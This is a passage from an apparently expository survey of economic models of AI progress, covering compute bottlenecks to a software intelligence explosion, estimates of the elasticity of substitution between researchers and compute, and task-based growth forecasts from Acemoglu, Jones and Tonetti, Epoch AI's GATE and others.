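As before, A is the efficiency of AI software, λ measures how much extra research effort adds at any one time, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. AI does the research, so L grows in proportion to A, while C stays fixed. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when growth in A is explosive. In the notation used here, their conditions are:

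| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ > β |
| σ equal to 1 | (1 − α)λ > β |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 |

When σ is above 1, research effort eventually depends almost entirely on labour, and the condition is the one from the previous section. When σ is below 1, research effort approaches its ceiling and extra AI researchers stop helping. Growth can then keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because it would mean that a fixed team of humans could set off an explosion without any AI researchers.

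These conditions describe the very long run. A ceiling exists whenever σ is below 1, but at a σ of 0.99 with equal weights it is 2^99, or about 6 followed by 29 zeros, which no real process would get near. A forecaster therefore needs to know how far σ is below 1.

Growth can still accelerate temporarily when research effort has a ceiling. It speeds up as long as a 1% increase in labour raises research effort by more than β/λ per cent. Suppose λ/β is 3, near the top of the central estimates for software, and the weights are equal. Growth then accelerates until software is 2^(−1/ρ) times as efficient as it was at the start. The ceiling on research effort happens to be the same multiple of its starting level. The multiple is about 6 if ρ is −0.4, 32 if it is −0.2 and 1,000 if it is −0.1. After that, software keeps improving, but at a falling rate.

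Even without a ceiling, the need for compute can stop an explosion. Ho and Whitfill estimate that AI companies spend between 59% and 75% of their research money on compute, and under standard assumptions this share equals α. With Cobb-Douglas and an α of two-thirds, an explosion requires λ/β above 3. None of their estimates of λ/β for language models, computer vision or reinforcement learning is that high.

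### Reading σ from what companies buy

Whitfill and Wu also tried to estimate σ for AI research. They assumed that companies choose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute for the research they want to do. In a CES function this gives

log(C/L) = σ log(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. If researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute, a company with a σ of 0.5 will use 1.4 times as much compute per researcher, and one with a σ of 2 will use four times as much. Plotting the logarithm of compute per researcher against the logarithm of the price ratio therefore gives a line whose slope is σ.

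The dataset has 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. Staff numbers came from a business database. Wages came from financial statements where available, and otherwise from job postings and salary websites. The price of compute was the rental price of the chips each company probably used, adjusted for speed.

No company publishes how much compute it uses for research, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied this ratio to every company and year, and they call the result their coarsest variable.

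They fitted two versions of the model, one using labour and total research compute as inputs, and the other using labour and the number of *near-frontier experiments*, meaning experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. They measured this number as research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a constant for how well results from smaller experiments carry over. They tried this second version because useful experiments may have to grow as the leading models grow.

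| Data used | σ with total research compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would make compute and labour perfect complements. So in the main results, labour can replace compute either easily or not at all.

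Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every check, but the estimate of 0.89 in the bottom row is a partial exception. Taken at face value, it is below their threshold, which would make compute and labour complements, and with equal weights it implies a ceiling of about 325. However, its standard error is 0.10, so the true value could easily be 1 or slightly more.

### Why the same data give opposite answers

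Suppose the price of a unit of compute halves while a company's wages and staff stay the same, and the company responds by using eight times as much compute. This implies a σ of 3, because 2³ = 8.

Now suppose the company's largest training run also became eight times as big. A near-frontier experiment then needs eight times as much compute at half the price per unit, so it costs four times as much as before. The company still runs the same number of these experiments per researcher. It did not replace any of them with labour when they became much more expensive, which implies a σ of 0.

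The two calculations use the same spending and differ only in the unit of compute. Similarly, at the real companies, the price of compute fell sharply relative to wages, but training runs grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Compute's share of spending grew whichever unit is used. This suggests that compute and researchers are substitutes if compute was getting cheaper relative to wages, and complements if it was getting more expensive.

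The assumed ratio of research to training compute is a particular problem for the near-frontier version. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments is the same in every observation, so one of the two inputs never varies. Whitfill and Wu warn that the version's estimate could therefore be badly wrong. The assumed ratio also explains some of the version's excellent fit (an R² of 0.98), because the regression uses training compute to predict a figure calculated from training compute.

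The ratio may be far from a third. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on final training runs. An error that multiplies every observation by the same number would not bias σ, because it changes only the constant in the regression. But a ratio that changed over the decade could bias σ in either version.

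Whitfill and Wu admit other weaknesses. Their data cover few companies and few years, their staff numbers include people who do no research, and their model treats all researchers as equally good. Prices and purchases can also influence each other. For example, if researchers became more productive, both their wages and their use of compute might rise. To address this, Whitfill and Wu tried local wage levels as a stand-in for what companies paid, and got estimates of 2.77 and 0.13.

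They don't choose between the versions. The total-compute version has better data, but if it were right, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate of σ. The estimate fell from 2.58 to about zero. I count this as modest evidence for some dependence on the size of frontier models, though not for a value of zero specifically.

### Epoch AI's case for a bottleneck

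Before that study, forecasters had borrowed σ from other industries. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett used an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. They argued that with a value this low, a software explosion would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold. The calculation above gives a similar answer of about fivefold if λ/β is 3 and the weights are equal.

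Erdil and Barnett said they knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, and that it could be 1 or more. But they thought forecasters should start by expecting complements here, because complements are common elsewhere in the economy. They also noted that, of the software fields they had looked at, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, although, as they say, it can't show whether labour could replace them. Finally, better programming tools have automated a lot of research work over the years without dramatically accelerating science.

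A 2026 article by Anson Ho for Epoch AI adds a reason specific to AI. Some software improvements help more in larger training runs, as the comparison of LSTMs and Transformers suggested. When researchers extrapolated those experiments to the largest runs, they estimated a total efficiency gain of more than 20,000-fold. Most of it came from the move to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, and the benefits of both depend on scale. If most software progress works like this, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would lose much of what has driven it. They would also find it harder to recognise good ideas. For example, training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time.

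Ho concedes that the evidence comes largely from one set of small experiments. Better training data may also explain much of recent progress, and its benefits might depend less on scale.

### Davidson's case against it

Tom Davidson set out the opposing case in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He had heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15. With equal weights, those estimates limit the speed-up in AI software progress to between about 2 and 100 times. He asks readers to take these ceilings literally. At a ρ of −0.4, an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could make AI software improve only about six times as fast as it does now.

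Davidson finds a maximum below 10 implausible and a maximum below 30 somewhat implausible. Very capable researchers could have better ideas, learn more from small experiments, stop unpromising ones early and make every piece of software run faster. He doubts that figures from manufacturing carry over, because a washing-machine factory has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment. He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

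This argument infers ρ from a judgement about the maximum speed, so the result depends on α. A maximum of at least 30 requires a ρ above about −0.2 with equal weights, or above about −0.12 with Ho and Whitfill's weight of two-thirds on compute. Davidson treats α as less important than ρ, but someone who shares his intuition about speed and accepts the higher weight should put ρ closer to zero than he does.

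Some of Davidson's other arguments do not depend on guessing a maximum. Economists' estimates usually measure what happens when an industry gets more workers, not when its workers become smarter or think faster. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how fast progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee. Their median guess was six times as fast.

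Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods. Davidson's explanation, which he takes from the economist Charles Jones, is that people eventually invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. A human industry might need decades to do this, but fast-thinking AI researchers might need only days or weeks. There may also be several routes to better AI, and research could shift to whichever one needs the least compute.

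Some of this implies that σ is not constant. If researchers can reorganise their work around scarce compute, σ is low at first and higher later. A CES function cannot represent that change because it has one σ for every mix of researchers and compute, at every date.

Despite the long argument, the two sides' forecasts are fairly close. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could multiply effective compute by 100,000 in under a year. Ho, who leans towards the view that bottlenecks are strong, gives about 15% for software progress of that size in a year.

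### Far from today's mix

Forethought also objects to how far forecasters extrapolate the CES function. Economists typically estimate σ in places where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold. In a software explosion, the ratio of labour to compute would change by several orders of magnitude. Davidson calls the extrapolation heroic and says that economists chose the CES form mainly for its theoretical convenience.

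Past progress can help test values of ρ, because the ratio of compute to researchers in AI has changed so much. As a rough guess, suppose that since 2012 compute for experiments has grown 100-million-fold and the research workforce 1,000-fold, and that the two are equally important today. With a ρ of −0.4, compute would have been so scarce in 2012 that doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by less than 1%. With a ρ of −0.2, the gain would have been about 6%. Both figures seem far too low for a period in which a few researchers' ideas transformed the field.

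A related thought experiment starts with today's chips and a single researcher. If labor and computing power are weighted equally, a ρ of −0.4 implies that no number of extra researchers could make progress more than six times as fast. The thousands of people now in the field surely make progress more than six times as fast as one person would.

Defenders of the CES function have a good answer to the thought experiment. Equal weights make sense only when more of either input would be valuable, which seems to be true now, since companies pay heavily for both. The lone researcher could not use all the chips already available, so more compute would be worth almost nothing and the weights would be far from equal. The historical problem is harder to answer, because companies were already competing for AI researchers in the 2010s.

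The near-frontier version fits the history better, because training runs have grown along with research compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments has not grown by orders of magnitude. Davidson's separate objection to this version is that the number of such experiments the whole world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. If these experiments were the bottleneck, progress should have slowed. But the worldwide total may be the wrong measure, because a company that spends 100 times as much on its largest model can also spend 100 times as much on tests and run as many near-frontier experiments as before.

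### Ideas that make experiments cheaper

Another objection is that a CES function is static. It gives the research effort that today's labour and compute produce, but an explosion depends on how today's discoveries affect tomorrow's research. The usual reply is that the function can be used within a growth equation, as Whitfill and Wu do. Ideas then accumulate in A, and σ controls how labour and compute combine at each moment.

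This reply does not specify which inputs the accumulated ideas improve. In Whitfill and Wu's equation, better software increases the number of AI researchers but not the number of experiments. Davidson argues that it should increase both, since doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability.

One more exponent can represent both views. Suppose that when software efficiency doubles, the number of useful experiments rises by a factor of 2^c. Compute then enters the CES function as A^c × C, and labour still grows in proportion to A. For a σ below 1 and a c between 0 and 1, research effort eventually grows in line with the slower input, A^c. The condition for an explosion becomes

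cλ > β

If c is 0, the bottleneck is as strict as Whitfill and Wu found. If c is 1, both inputs and research effort grow at the same rate, and the condition for an explosion is λ > β for any σ. If c is between 0 and 1, an explosion is possible but needs a higher λ/β. With a c of 0.5, for example, λ/β must be above 2. For the long-run question, c can therefore matter more than the exact value of σ.

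The near-frontier version corresponds to a c of 0. Better software makes a company's experiments and its large training runs more efficient by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change. A company could partly avoid this by holding its models' capability constant for a while and reducing the computing power needed to train and run them. Its experiments would also need less computing power, and it could later use the larger workforce to work on capability.

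Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, present the dispute in much the same way and describe the evidence on compute as mixed. They read the limited data as suggesting that a software explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow, but they say it is unclear whether experiments do. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at ever larger scales, but they can already extrapolate from very small ones, and more research could improve the extrapolation.

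### Estimates and proposed experiments from 2026

In some models, an explosion can happen even when σ is below 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* applies a CES function to the many separate tasks that make up AI research. Its σ is 0.61, taken from an economic model of automation, and its simulations draw values between 0 and 0.83. An explosion happens in 49% of the simulations.

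The difference is that the weights change as AI gradually learns more of the tasks, so the share that only people can do shrinks and holds research back less. Uncertainty about σ accounts for only 2% of the variation in whether an explosion happens, compared with 45% for the rate of efficiency progress. But the bottleneck in this model is human labour. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it can't settle the dispute between Epoch AI and Davidson.

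Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 estimates of σ inconclusive. They doubt that anyone knows the right equation for combining people, AI and compute, and suggest directly measuring how strong the feedback loop is now. By their rough calculation, AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise in a general capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the figure has been around 9% since coding agents arrived and is rising. Measuring the loop directly avoids choosing an equation for the present, but a forecast still needs one, because σ affects how quickly the 9% would fall as compute became scarce.

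Cunningham and colleagues would like AI companies to run an experiment that gives research teams random amounts of labour and compute. Ho and Whitfill proposed a similar experiment in 2025, with random compute budgets for different researchers. Because the experiment would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour in place of human labour, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

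A survey that asks how much doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress would have trouble estimating σ. With equal weights and a λ of 1, the doubling speeds up progress by 41% if ρ is 0 and by 38% if ρ is −0.4. No manager could tell these apart, although adding researchers can speed up progress without limit if ρ is 0 but only about sixfold if ρ is −0.4. With 100 times the labour, progress would be 10 times as fast if ρ is 0 and about four times as fast if ρ is −0.4. An experiment with AI researchers could plausibly test a difference that large.

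## Why do economic models of AI give such different growth forecasts?

Forecasts for the whole economy disagree even more than forecasts for AI research. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collects estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade, which range from 0.1% to 30%. By 2035, the gap between the lowest and highest is nearly a quadrillion dollars. The differences come mainly from three assumptions: how readily one kind of work can replace another, how quickly AI takes over work, and whether any essential work is left for people.

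### Ninety per cent of the work for free

Most recent growth models of AI are *task-based*. They treat output as the combined result of many tasks, from driving lorries to drafting contracts, and treat AI as a machine that takes over a growing share of them. The tasks usually combine through a CES function, with tasks in the place of researchers and compute. If all tasks have equal weight,

Y = (average of Yᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

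where Y is output, Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, ρ is (σ − 1)/σ as before, and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

Suppose AI makes a share f of the tasks free and unlimited, and the people who do the other tasks carry on as before. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the free tasks' terms in the average shrink to zero. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − f))^(σ/(1 − σ))

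When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1, so the gain is 1/(1 − f), and automating 90% of tasks multiplies output by ten. When σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling, because unlimited output of even one task would make total output unlimited.

Workers whose tasks AI has taken over could also move to the remaining tasks. If they all do, each remaining task gets ten times as many workers, which raises output another tenfold. The exponent becomes 1/(1 − σ). The table shows the factor by which output grows when AI takes over 90% of tasks.

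| σ between tasks | Displaced workers stop working | Displaced workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (no gain) | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 or more | no ceiling | no ceiling |

The 10 in the top row comes from *Amdahl's law*, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for programs that run partly in parallel. Even if 90% of a program's running time shrinks to nothing, the other 10% takes as long as before, so the program runs at most ten times as fast. In the economic version, σ is 0, so every unit of output needs a fixed amount of every task, and people spend all the time they save on the remaining tasks. The same formula, 1/(1 − f), also describes an economy with a σ of 0.5 in which nobody changes jobs. Applying Amdahl's law to a whole economy therefore requires specific assumptions about both substitution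 and workers' mobility.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply the version without job changes to realistic shares of the economy. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. If AI did all of it with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by 2% with a σ of 0.5, and by less than 1% with their preferred 0.3. If AI did all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, GDP would rise by less than a fifth with a σ of 0.3 and by half with 0.5, and would more than triple with 0.75.

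Unlimited AI is an extreme assumption in the other direction. Erdil and Besiroglu derive the hundredfold gain in the table in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), but warn that it depends on an enormous number of AI workers. If AI added only nine times the human input to each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with every task automated. They estimate that the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most about 100 million simulated workers.

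### A formula that keeps the estimate small

The best-known low forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). According to Jones and Tonetti, it predicts that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity (TFP) growth over the next decade. TFP is the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Potlogea and Ho put the implied rise in US GDP at under 2% over ten years in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025).

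Acemoglu's estimate rests on a first-order formula:

productivity gain = share of GDP in the affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

If AI affects tasks worth 5% of GDP and makes them 15% cheaper, productivity rises by the product of the two, 0.75%. This formula does not contain σ, the elasticity of substitution, because every reasonable production function gives the same answer for small changes. A forecaster who expects small changes can therefore avoid the hardest parameter to estimate.

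A cost saving cannot exceed 100%, so the formula also caps the gain at the affected share of GDP. This cap hardly matters for a share of 5%, because making those tasks free and unlimited would raise output by only 5.3% even in the full equation with a σ of 0.5. For a share of 50%, the formula allows a gain of at most 50%, but in the full equation output doubles if displaced workers stop working and quadruples if they move to other tasks. The formula also omits any effect of AI on the pace of research.

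Acemoglu's low forecast therefore comes mainly from his estimate of how much work AI will affect within ten years. The linear form of his model seriously limits the forecast only if that estimate is far too low. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of his empirical choices and got 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year, at least seven times his figure.

### Why growth economists chose weak links

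Growth economists had a historical reason for setting σ below 1. Joseph Zeira's 1998 model of automation has a σ of exactly 1 and a long-run growth rate of g/(1 − α), where g is the growth rate of general technology and α is the importance of the automated tasks. In this model, growth and the share of income going to the owners of capital both rise as machines take over more tasks. But in the United States both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century.

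Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, removed the conflict by making tasks complements. With K for capital, L for labour and f for the automated share of tasks, their equation is

Y = A[f(K/f)^ρ + (1 − f)(L/(1 − f))^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ below 0

Capital is spread over the automated tasks and labour over the rest. Economists call this a *weak-link* model, because the scarcest tasks limit output.

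Automation has two opposite effects on capital's share of income in this equation. It gives capital more tasks to do, but it also makes the products of those tasks cheaper, and when σ is below 1, people spend a smaller share of their income on things that become cheaper. The second effect is called *Baumol's cost disease*, after the economist William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Farming is the standard example. As these industries shrink, growth depends more on the parts of the economy that are essential and hard to improve.

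If a constant fraction x of the remaining tasks is automated each year, growth per person settles at x/(1 − σ). If σ is 0.5 and x is 1%, growth is 2% a year. In the chapter's example, capital's share of income rises from zero to about a third and stays there, so people still earn about two-thirds of income even as the share of tasks they do falls towards zero.

This example rules out explosive growth because automation proceeds at a steady rate and never finishes. The equation alone does not rule it out. Jones and Tonetti note that the chapter allows explosive growth if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

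A 2016 model by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo offers a rival explanation of the same history. In it, people invent new tasks for themselves as quickly as machines take over old ones, so the automated share of tasks stays constant, and growth and capital's share of income can too. Twentieth-century data on growth and capital's share fit both explanations, so the data can't show whether people will eventually do almost nothing, as in the first explanation, or always have work, as in the second.

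### What would make growth run away

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) models production without separate tasks. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between information technology and other inputs, such as labour, energy and materials. If σ is above 1, production shifts towards the fastest-improving input and growth can rise without limit. If σ is below 1, further improvements in computers eventually stop mattering. Substitution by consumers can raise growth only towards the rate of the fastest-improving industry.

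Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes one of Nordhaus's simulations, in which labour is constant, technology makes capital 10% more productive every year, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is 1.25. Growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation stays the same, and capital takes a rising share of income.

Nordhaus then looked for signs of this in US data. If a singularity were approaching, six measurable quantities should have been moving in a particular direction, but four were moving the other way. Productivity growth, for example, was slowing. He also compared prices and spending for 89 categories of consumption since 1929. The categories whose relative prices fell tended to shrink as a share of people's budgets, as Baumol would have predicted. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

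His tests are good evidence that information technology had not behaved as a substitute for other inputs up to the mid-2010s. They are weaker evidence about AI that can do a whole job, because his equation keeps σ constant over time. If a technology helps workers until it can replace them, σ would rise from below 1 to above 1, and data from before the change would not predict it.

Erdil and Besiroglu start from that later stage. If AI can do everything that workers do, then people can build more labour in the same way that they build more machines. Write output as

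Y = AK^a

where K now includes AI workers and a says how much output rises when all the physical inputs rise together. Add an equation for research progress with Jones's λ and β from earlier, paid for out of output. Growth becomes hyperbolic when

a + λ/β > 1

Bloom and colleagues' estimates for the US economy put λ/β at about 0.32, so an a of just over 0.68 is enough to cross the threshold. By a standard argument, a should be 1, because a second identical set of factories and workers would produce as much as the first. But people cannot build labour today, so a is only capital's share, around 0.35, and a + λ/β is 0.67, well below the threshold of 1. A full substitute for workers would take the same equation well above it.

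They also show that growth could exceed 30% a year, which they define as explosive, without any new ideas. They calculate that the hardware and electricity for one AI worker would cost about $15,000, based on an estimate of the computing done by a human brain. At that price, an economy that invests 20% of its output in machines and AI workers would grow by more than 30% a year. If the brain estimate were ten times higher, growth would not exceed 30% at 2023 prices, although computing keeps getting cheaper.

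Once AI replaces all labour and the sum is above 1, their first equation cannot produce steady growth or a plateau, so they weigh nine objections from outside the equation, including regulation and shortages of land and energy. Overall, they judge that widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century is about as likely as not.

### Twenty-three per cent growth in 2027

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, combines weak links with an AI workforce that people can build. It simulates a planner who divides the world's output among consumption, chips, AI research and other investment. For a task that AI can do, the human workers L and "digital workers" N simply add up, so Tᵢ = Lᵢ + Nᵢ. For other tasks, Tᵢ = Lᵢ. A CES function combines the tasks into a total T, and with the default settings

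Y = A × T^0.65 × K^0.35

The default ρ is −0.65, which means a σ of about 0.61. Users can choose any ρ from −5 to −0.2.

With its default settings, the model forecasts 23% growth in 2027. Growth passes 20% when AI has automated only about 30% of tasks, and 30% when it has automated between 50% and 70%. Potlogea and Ho, who helped explain the results for Epoch AI, call the default forecast far too aggressive. They had added three optional assumptions that slow growth: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how far automation will go, and workers never change tasks. With all three switched on, growth was still 12% when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation.

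GATE's equations exclude three possibilities. The first is an elasticity of substitution between tasks above 1, because Epoch AI wanted to study bottlenecks and kept ρ below zero. The second is a permanent human bottleneck, because the model always ends in full automation. The model can slow investment by making investors doubt that full automation will happen, but it still happens. The third is infinite output at a finite date. The model holds A constant, so AI does not speed up progress outside its own field, and growth tends to level off at a high rate after full automation. Epoch AI held A constant partly for practical reasons. If AI could raise A, many settings would produce hyperbolic growth, and the planner could not sensibly choose between plans that all lead to unlimited consumption.

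GATE's most optimistic simplification, listed in Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*, is to assume that software alone can replace people in every task, even though physical work would need robots. In the documentation, Epoch AI recommends the model for qualitative patterns and describes its exact numbers as much less reliable.

### The last few tasks

Jones and Tonetti get much slower growth from a similar structure. Within each task, machines and people are again perfect substitutes:

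Yᵢ = ψₖᵢKᵢ + ψₗᵢLᵢ

Machines and workers each have a productivity, ψ, at each task, and a firm automates a task when the machine becomes cheaper than the worker. A CES function with an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.3 then combines the tasks into output. Output also pays for research, which improves the machines and leads firms to automate more tasks.

This model uses two sets of numbers. The first continues the historical trend in American business, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. The second assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points. The model combines each set with three assumptions about the distant future: machines eventually do everything, people always keep 3% of tasks, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

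| | Machines improve as in business generally | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the near term | 2.5% a year by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| If machines eventually do everything | explosion, but not this century | infinite income before 2060 |
| If people always keep 3% of tasks | growth ends near 0.5% a year | growth eventually slows in the same way |

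With the first set of numbers, the three assumptions give indistinguishable paths for about 75 years. By 2060, incomes are 13% higher than they would be at constant growth. After the 75 years, growth explodes under one assumption, slows under another to the rate at which people get better at the last 3% of tasks, and climbs slowly towards 19% a year under the third. A small difference at the far end of the equation, which no existing data can test, therefore determines whether growth explodes or nearly stagnates, but someone who wants a forecast for 2060 can ignore it. With the second set of numbers, the difference starts to matter within a few decades.

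The draft is marked as preliminary, and its numbers may change. Charles Jones states its general lesson more simply in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), arguing that growth won't accelerate greatly until AI has removed the great majority of weak links.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches the opposite long-run conclusion without assuming that AI does all work. He divides work into *bottleneck* tasks, which are essential for growth, and *supplementary* tasks, which are not. Once AI can in principle do anything of economic value, companies use it for every bottleneck. Output then becomes a constant times compute plus a constant times labour, so it grows with the stock of compute. Labour's share of income goes to zero, and wages settle at the value of the compute needed to reproduce a person's work. Restrepo thinks much of today's work may never be automated, because it isn't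 important enough to justify the compute (Fortune, 2026).

People keep some tasks forever in both Restrepo's model and one of Jones and Tonetti's cases, but growth slows only in Jones and Tonetti's case. This is because Jones and Tonetti make every task essential by giving them all the same low σ, while Restrepo lets some tasks be dispensable. If the last human jobs are like caring for a confused patient at night, one of Jones and Tonetti's examples, the forecast depends on whether the rest of the economy can keep growing without more of that care.

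*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, expresses the choice of equations as an assumption about how complex tasks can get. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, AI eventually does them all and wages collapse. If there are enough tasks of ever greater complexity, people always have work and wages can keep rising. Data on the tasks AI has already mastered cannot show how task complexity is distributed at the upper end.

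The table sets the models side by side.

| Model | How tasks or inputs combine | Can machines do every task? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | linear formula without σ | only a small share in ten years | under 0.1 points a year more TFP growth |
| Aghion and colleagues | σ below 1 | almost, but never quite, in the steady-growth example | steady growth |
| Nordhaus | one σ between information and other inputs | no separate tasks | singularity not near |
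| Erdil and Besiroglu | AI workers replace people one for one | yes, in the two main arguments | about even odds of growth above 30% this century |
| *GATE* | σ of 0.61 by default | yes, always | 23% growth in 2027 by default |
| Jones and Tonetti | σ of 0.3 | yes, no or nearly | 2.5% growth in 2075, or infinite income before 2060 |
| Restrepo | some tasks essential, others not | all the essential ones | growth follows compute |

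GATE and Jones and Tonetti's model both keep the number of tasks fixed. Epoch AI acknowledges that new kinds of human work could prevent full automation, but left them out of GATE because they would complicate the calculation. Jones and Tonetti leave out new tasks because, when every task is essential, adding one adds another weak link and can lower output, which is a strange way to represent an invention. They instead treat inventions as better ways of doing old tasks, such as tilling soil with a tractor in place of an ox. This simplifies the model, but it excludes the creation of new tasks, which Acemoglu and Restrepo use to explain the stability of the past.

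### Substitution or speed?

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the gap between the two camps largely to weak links, which economists think seriously constrain growth. The formula x/(1 − σ) from the steady-growth example provides a rough check. In the table, x is the fraction of the remaining tasks that machines take over each year.

| x | Growth with a σ of 0.3 | Growth with a σ of 0.61 |
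|---|---|---|
| 1.7%, Jones and Tonetti's starting value for business | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| 4%, their starting value for the computer industry | 5.7% | 10% |
| 12%, or roughly 30% of all tasks in three years | 17% | 31% |

The formula ignores the time needed to build machines, so it overstates growth when automation is fast. Still, switching from Jones and Tonetti's σ to GATE's nearly doubles growth, while switching from the slowest automation to the fastest multiplies it by seven. The two models differ mostly because Jones and Tonetti base the pace of automation on the past 70 years, while GATE bases it on an assumption about how much compute full automation needs.

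*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), a critique of the weak-links argument, forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, far above Jones's fastest scenario, mainly on the grounds that automation will come sooner than Jones allows.

Jones and Tonetti's estimate of the pace of automation is uncertain. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each one at different dates. By this measure, the automated share for American business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. They call the measurement "heroic". When they halve the automation rate, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than workers falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

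RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* tests a structural difference with a Monte Carlo simulation of two economies, one in which AI is a tool that helps workers and one in which it consists of agents that replace them. With agents, annual growth is 3.8 percentage points higher on average and 2.6 points higher at the median, and GDP in 2045 is about 3.6 times as large. But the results of this comparison vary greatly, and one of the best predictors of the difference between the two economies is a parameter, the number of agents that a given amount of compute can run.

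### What the evidence says about σ

No one has measured σ between the tasks of a whole economy. Modellers usually borrow estimates from studies of how readily capital replaces labour, most of which find values below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite individual estimates of 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7, and a review of many studies that argues for an average of 0.3. Epoch AI took its default from a study that gives a range of 0.45–0.87. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that at least one well-known estimate is above 1, and that much of the disagreement comes from differences in the studies' methods.

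Modellers also interpret these figures differently. Epoch AI uses the capital–labour estimate directly as the σ between tasks, while Jones and Tonetti treat it as an upper limit. They argue that when capital gets cheaper, firms use more of it on tasks that are already automated and also automate new tasks. Both responses make capital look like a good substitute for labour, but only the first reflects σ between tasks. If their model is right, the true σ between tasks must be lower than the estimate. This explains why they chose 0.3 when Epoch AI chose 0.61 from overlapping evidence.

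The choice affects a 2023 argument by Erdil and Besiroglu. They wrote that only a ρ below about −2 would prevent a massive rise in output after partial automation, and that such values were probably implausible. A σ of 0.3 puts ρ below that threshold, at −2.3, but output would still rise 27-fold if AI took over 90% of tasks and workers moved to the remaining ones.

Computers provide a more direct test. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, so if computing could easily replace other inputs, its share of income should have soared. According to Jones and Tonetti, computers' share of American business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones making the same point, that people now have about 100 million times the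 computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s on their desks, yet the American economy has kept growing at about 2% a year.

This is the best evidence for weak links, but it comes from machines that people had to direct. As Jones says, a computer can invert a matrix quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. An AI that also made that decision would be doing one of the tasks that held older computers back. In a task-based model, this changes f rather than σ, so σ could stay at 0.3 while the effect of computing on growth changed completely.

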